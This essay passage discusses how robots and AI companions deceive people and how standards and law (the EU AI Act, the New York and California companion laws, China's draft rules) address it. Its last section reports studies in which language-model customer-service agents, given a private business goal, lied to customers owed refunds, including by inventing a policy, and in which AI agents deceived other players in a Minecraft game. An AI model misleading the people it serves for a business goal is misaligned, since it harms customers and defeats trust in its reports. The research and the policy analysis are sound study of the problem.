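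A quality mark would be less drastic. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics ran a pilot project for a mark that would assess products on security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability, transparency and well-being. The list does not include deception, though the Sharkeys think it could be added. Assessors would need to examine deception separately, because a robot with excellent data security can still mislead people into thinking it has feelings. Buyers would also need to know what the mark covered, or it could give them a false sense of safety.

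The Sharkeys also propose narrower measures. The law could stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to sell them things, require companies to be explicit about any data they share, and limit advertisements that exaggerate a robot's abilities. Their example of exaggeration is the claim that the toy robot Cozmo had "real emotions". These rules would be easier to enforce than a general ban on deception, because an inspector can read an advertisement or check where data goes without working out what a user believes.

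### Four levels of anthropomorphic deception

Designers also need to decide how humanlike a particular robot should be. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose grading robots by what they claim about themselves. They use three properties, each of which builds on the one before:

- Humanlikeness means looking, moving or communicating enough like a person to make people treat the machine as humanlike.
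- Agency means acting independently towards goals.
- Selfhood means having a lasting identity and an inner life, with emotions, beliefs and desires.

| Level | What the robot claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None of the three | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | No deception to justify |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, while making clear that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is "just a robot" | Most uses |
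| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
| 3: explicit | All three | A robot that tells a suicidal person it will miss them | Rare emergencies |

Babel and colleagues want users or their guardians to give consent at every level. The robot would discuss the terms with the user instead of leaving them buried in a user agreement. It would explain who is involved, what it is trying to achieve, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, and go through example situations to make sure the user understood.

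The framework partly answers the Sharkeys' objection to reminders. Babel and colleagues think a scheduling assistant can be just as useful if it keeps reminding users that it is a machine, but a robot teacher or therapeutic companion might need Level 2. They acknowledge the difficulty of deciding when and how to tell a child that the friendly tutor isn't a person, which they call "Santa Claus AI".

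A single remark can also change a robot's level. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is at Level 0, but if it says "I love to vacuum!" it moves to Level 3, because it has used a voice, called itself "I" and claimed a feeling. Babel and colleagues think it could return to Level 1 by adding that it was joking and that robots can't love things. This seems too easy, because the children who learned how the robot Cog worked still competed for its attention, so a correction does not reliably undo the effect of a cue. A company could also have its robot plead with a customer for ten minutes and then return it to Level 1 with a disclaimer.

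Robot pets fit the scheme badly. Babel and colleagues count even wordless movements that communicate emotion as a claim to humanlikeness. If a contented purr also counts as a claim to an inner feeling, a robot cat belongs at Level 3, which they would accept only in life-or-death situations. Yet robot pets probably comfort some people who know they are machines. The levels also measure only what a robot claims to have, so a plain vacuum cleaner that secretly filmed a family could stay at Level 0, although most people would consider it far worse than a robot coach that says "I believe in you!"

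Babel and colleagues call the framework a preliminary draft, meant to make designers think about choices they often make by default. It is useful for that, but as a legal rule it would need to account for who benefits and what the robot conceals.

### Voluntary standards

In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) complained that the 2010 principles mixed legal duties with ethical demands. Companies already had a legal duty not to deceive people for financial gain, such as when selling a product. But there was no general legal duty not to present a robot as something else, and Müller expected such misrepresentation to be rare.

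Engineering standards have since added some detail. British Standard 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016 and revised in 2023, treats deception as a hazard, as other standards treat sharp edges. It advises designers to avoid deceptive behaviour and appearance and to make a robot's nature clear.

IEEE 7001, a standard from an international engineering association, defines testable levels of transparency. For users, the lowest level above zero requires little more than clear documentation. At higher levels, a user can ask the robot why it just did something or what it would do in a given situation. The standard has separate levels for other groups, including bystanders and accident investigators. These levels could help expose a company that calls its robot "transparent" because the manual is online. However, a robot that explains its movements well could still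 mislead users about its nature, for example by saying that it is lonely.

The IEEE also began a project on nudging, P7008, in 2017. It covers both open and hidden suggestions or manipulations designers use to influence people's behaviour or emotions, so it includes influence that involves no false statement. Standards like these are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They are most useful to a company that already wants to behave well, or to a care home that can demand compliance before buying a robot.

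### European law

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles matter most here. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. Under its main rule on manipulation, a practice is illegal if:

1. the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
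3. they lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act covers AI in robots as well as on screens, so a robot that used barely perceptible changes in its voice to get the widower to sign away his savings would probably break this rule. Using the same changes to get him out for a walk probably would not, because the walk does him no significant harm. A robot that asks about his subscription only on cheerful evenings would probably be legal too. Article 5 does not ban a robot's claim to have emotions or intentions in itself, though Babel and colleagues suggest that the Act may already prohibit robots that make such claims. A robot that said "I missed you" would break Article 5 only if the remark were part of a manipulative practice that met all the conditions.

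A separate ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This is more precise than the fourth principle, which left "vulnerable" undefined. But loneliness is not on the list, and this ban also applies only where there is significant harm.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that it did not change that date. The Omnibus also added bans to Article 5 that start on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they do not affect the rules on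 manipulation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include humanoid robots and companion devices among their examples of interactive AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. Providers of such systems must tell people clearly and accessibly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI.

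Providers are exempt from this duty if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious in the circumstances that they were dealing with an AI. Most such people would recognise a talking lamp like ElliQ as a machine, so the duty may change little for robots of this kind. It may not be obvious to someone with dementia, though, and the Act's preamble says that providers should take account of age and disability if their system is meant for such groups. A company that sells robots to dementia wards would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption just because a healthy adult would recognise the robot as a machine.

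Very simple robots may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs. A cheap robot cat that follows fixed rules, such as purring when stroked, may not qualify, even though some of the clearest false beliefs reported in dementia research are about robot cats.

Disclosing that a robot uses AI does not tell people whether it has feelings or who benefits from its advice. Other rules cover part of this gap. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that businesses must generally tell people when they use an emotion recognition system, which could apply to a shop robot that reads customers' faces to adjust its sales pitch. Privacy law, rather than Article 50, would be the main protection against a robot that keeps filming after turning its face away.

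### Rules for AI companions elsewhere

New York and California require companies to give some of the reminders that researchers debate (WUWM, 2026). Both states wrote their laws with chatbots in mind, but their definitions are broad enough that they could cover a talking robot.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to AI that gives humanlike responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts voice assistants in stand-alone speakers unless they sustain a relationship or are likely to elicit emotional responses. The operator must tell people that they are interacting with AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that the AI is not human and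 that they should take a break.

California's general duty would rarely affect a robot that looks like a machine. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, applies whether or not anyone is likely to be fooled. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again every three hours if it continues. The law describes an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ, which the state's agency for older people gives to residents, seems to fit this description closely.

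In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of more detailed rules. The draft covered products and services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, which could include talking robots. Providers would have to make clear that users were dealing with AI, give extra reminders to people who showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have stopped providers from imitating an older user's relatives, so the widower's robot could not have spoken to him as his daughter, even if he found it comforting. This ban addresses a specific deception more directly than a reminder that the robot is not human, but it would also stop someone who fully understood the imitation from choosing it.

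### Lies that nobody designed

A regulator can ask a company to remove a misleading whimper because somebody put it there, but deception that a robot generates itself is harder to regulate. The Sharkeys discuss an early example from 2007, in which robots evolved deceptive signals to send to other robots. The Sharkeys still hold people responsible, because people set up the situation and decided what counted as success. Language models make the problem more pressing, since a companion robot may now say things to its owner that nobody has checked.

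Two studies from August 2026 used simulations to examine deception by AI agents. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, rental deposits and health insurance. In 64 of the 112 cases, the customer was entitled to what they asked for. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew this, so as not to mistake ignorance for lying. They then gave the model a private business goal that favoured refusing the customer, but did not tell it to lie.

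On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these conversations. GPT-5.5 and two other models never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54%, depending on how trusting the customer was. In one example, an agent that knew a customer was owed a refund made up a policy about opened packages. When the researchers told the models to deceive, the average rose to about 69%. How often a model lied when told to was a poor guide to how often it lied without being told. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, lied in over 85% of conversations when told to, but in 9% to 16% when given only the business goal.

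The customer was another AI agent, and the researchers could adjust how much it trusted the company. Among the 11 models that lied most, the most trusting customers detected 32% of lies and the least trusting detected 72%. The researchers designed trusting customers to check less, so this is weak evidence of how real people behave. But it suggests why lies from a companion robot could be especially effective, since its owner may never think to check what it says.

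*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied deception through movement as well as speech, using a version of the game Among Us built inside Minecraft, a virtual world made of blocks. Two of the eight players are secret impostors who try to kill the others without being caught, while the rest complete tasks and vote to expel suspects. Twelve AI models that can process images played 1,152 matches in every combination of roles. The best impostor won 71% of its matches, and the worst two won about 37% each.

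The three most successful impostors pretended to do ordinary tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. This fake work resembles a robot looking away while it films more closely than any lie in a text conversation does. But with only six models, the comparison cannot show that pretending made the successful ones win.

The game is also much weaker evidence of spontaneous deception than the customer-service study, because it gives impostors a reason to deceive and makes deception part of their role. Some prompts in an earlier set of 192 matches explained deceptive tactics, though those in the main comparison gave only the rules and the role. The agents had a full map with the last known positions of other players. When impostors had to rely on what they could see, they killed nobody in ten games. A household robot faces similar limits on what it can see,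 but its owner's routines are much easier to predict than the movements of six opponents.

Current rules cover such behaviour only partly. The duty to disclose that a robot uses AI does not stop it from lying about a refund. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is more useful because it covers the effects of manipulation as well as its aims and, according to the Act's preamble, does not require anyone to have intended the harm. But lawyers could dispute whether a model used a "purposefully" deceptive technique if no person chose it. Many such lies, such as one that cost a customer a month's subscription, would also do too little harm for Article 5 to apply.

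Holding companies responsible for the incentives they give their robots would help, whether or not they wrote the lies. A manufacturer that tells a robot to keep customers subscribed can foresee that the robot may mislead someone who wants to cancel. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer can give it that goal and test it on a simulated customer who is entitled to cancel, then repeat the test whenever the model or the goal changes. The customer-service study also found that training models on honest conversations made them lie less under the same pressure, so a company that finds a problem has at least one way to reduce it.
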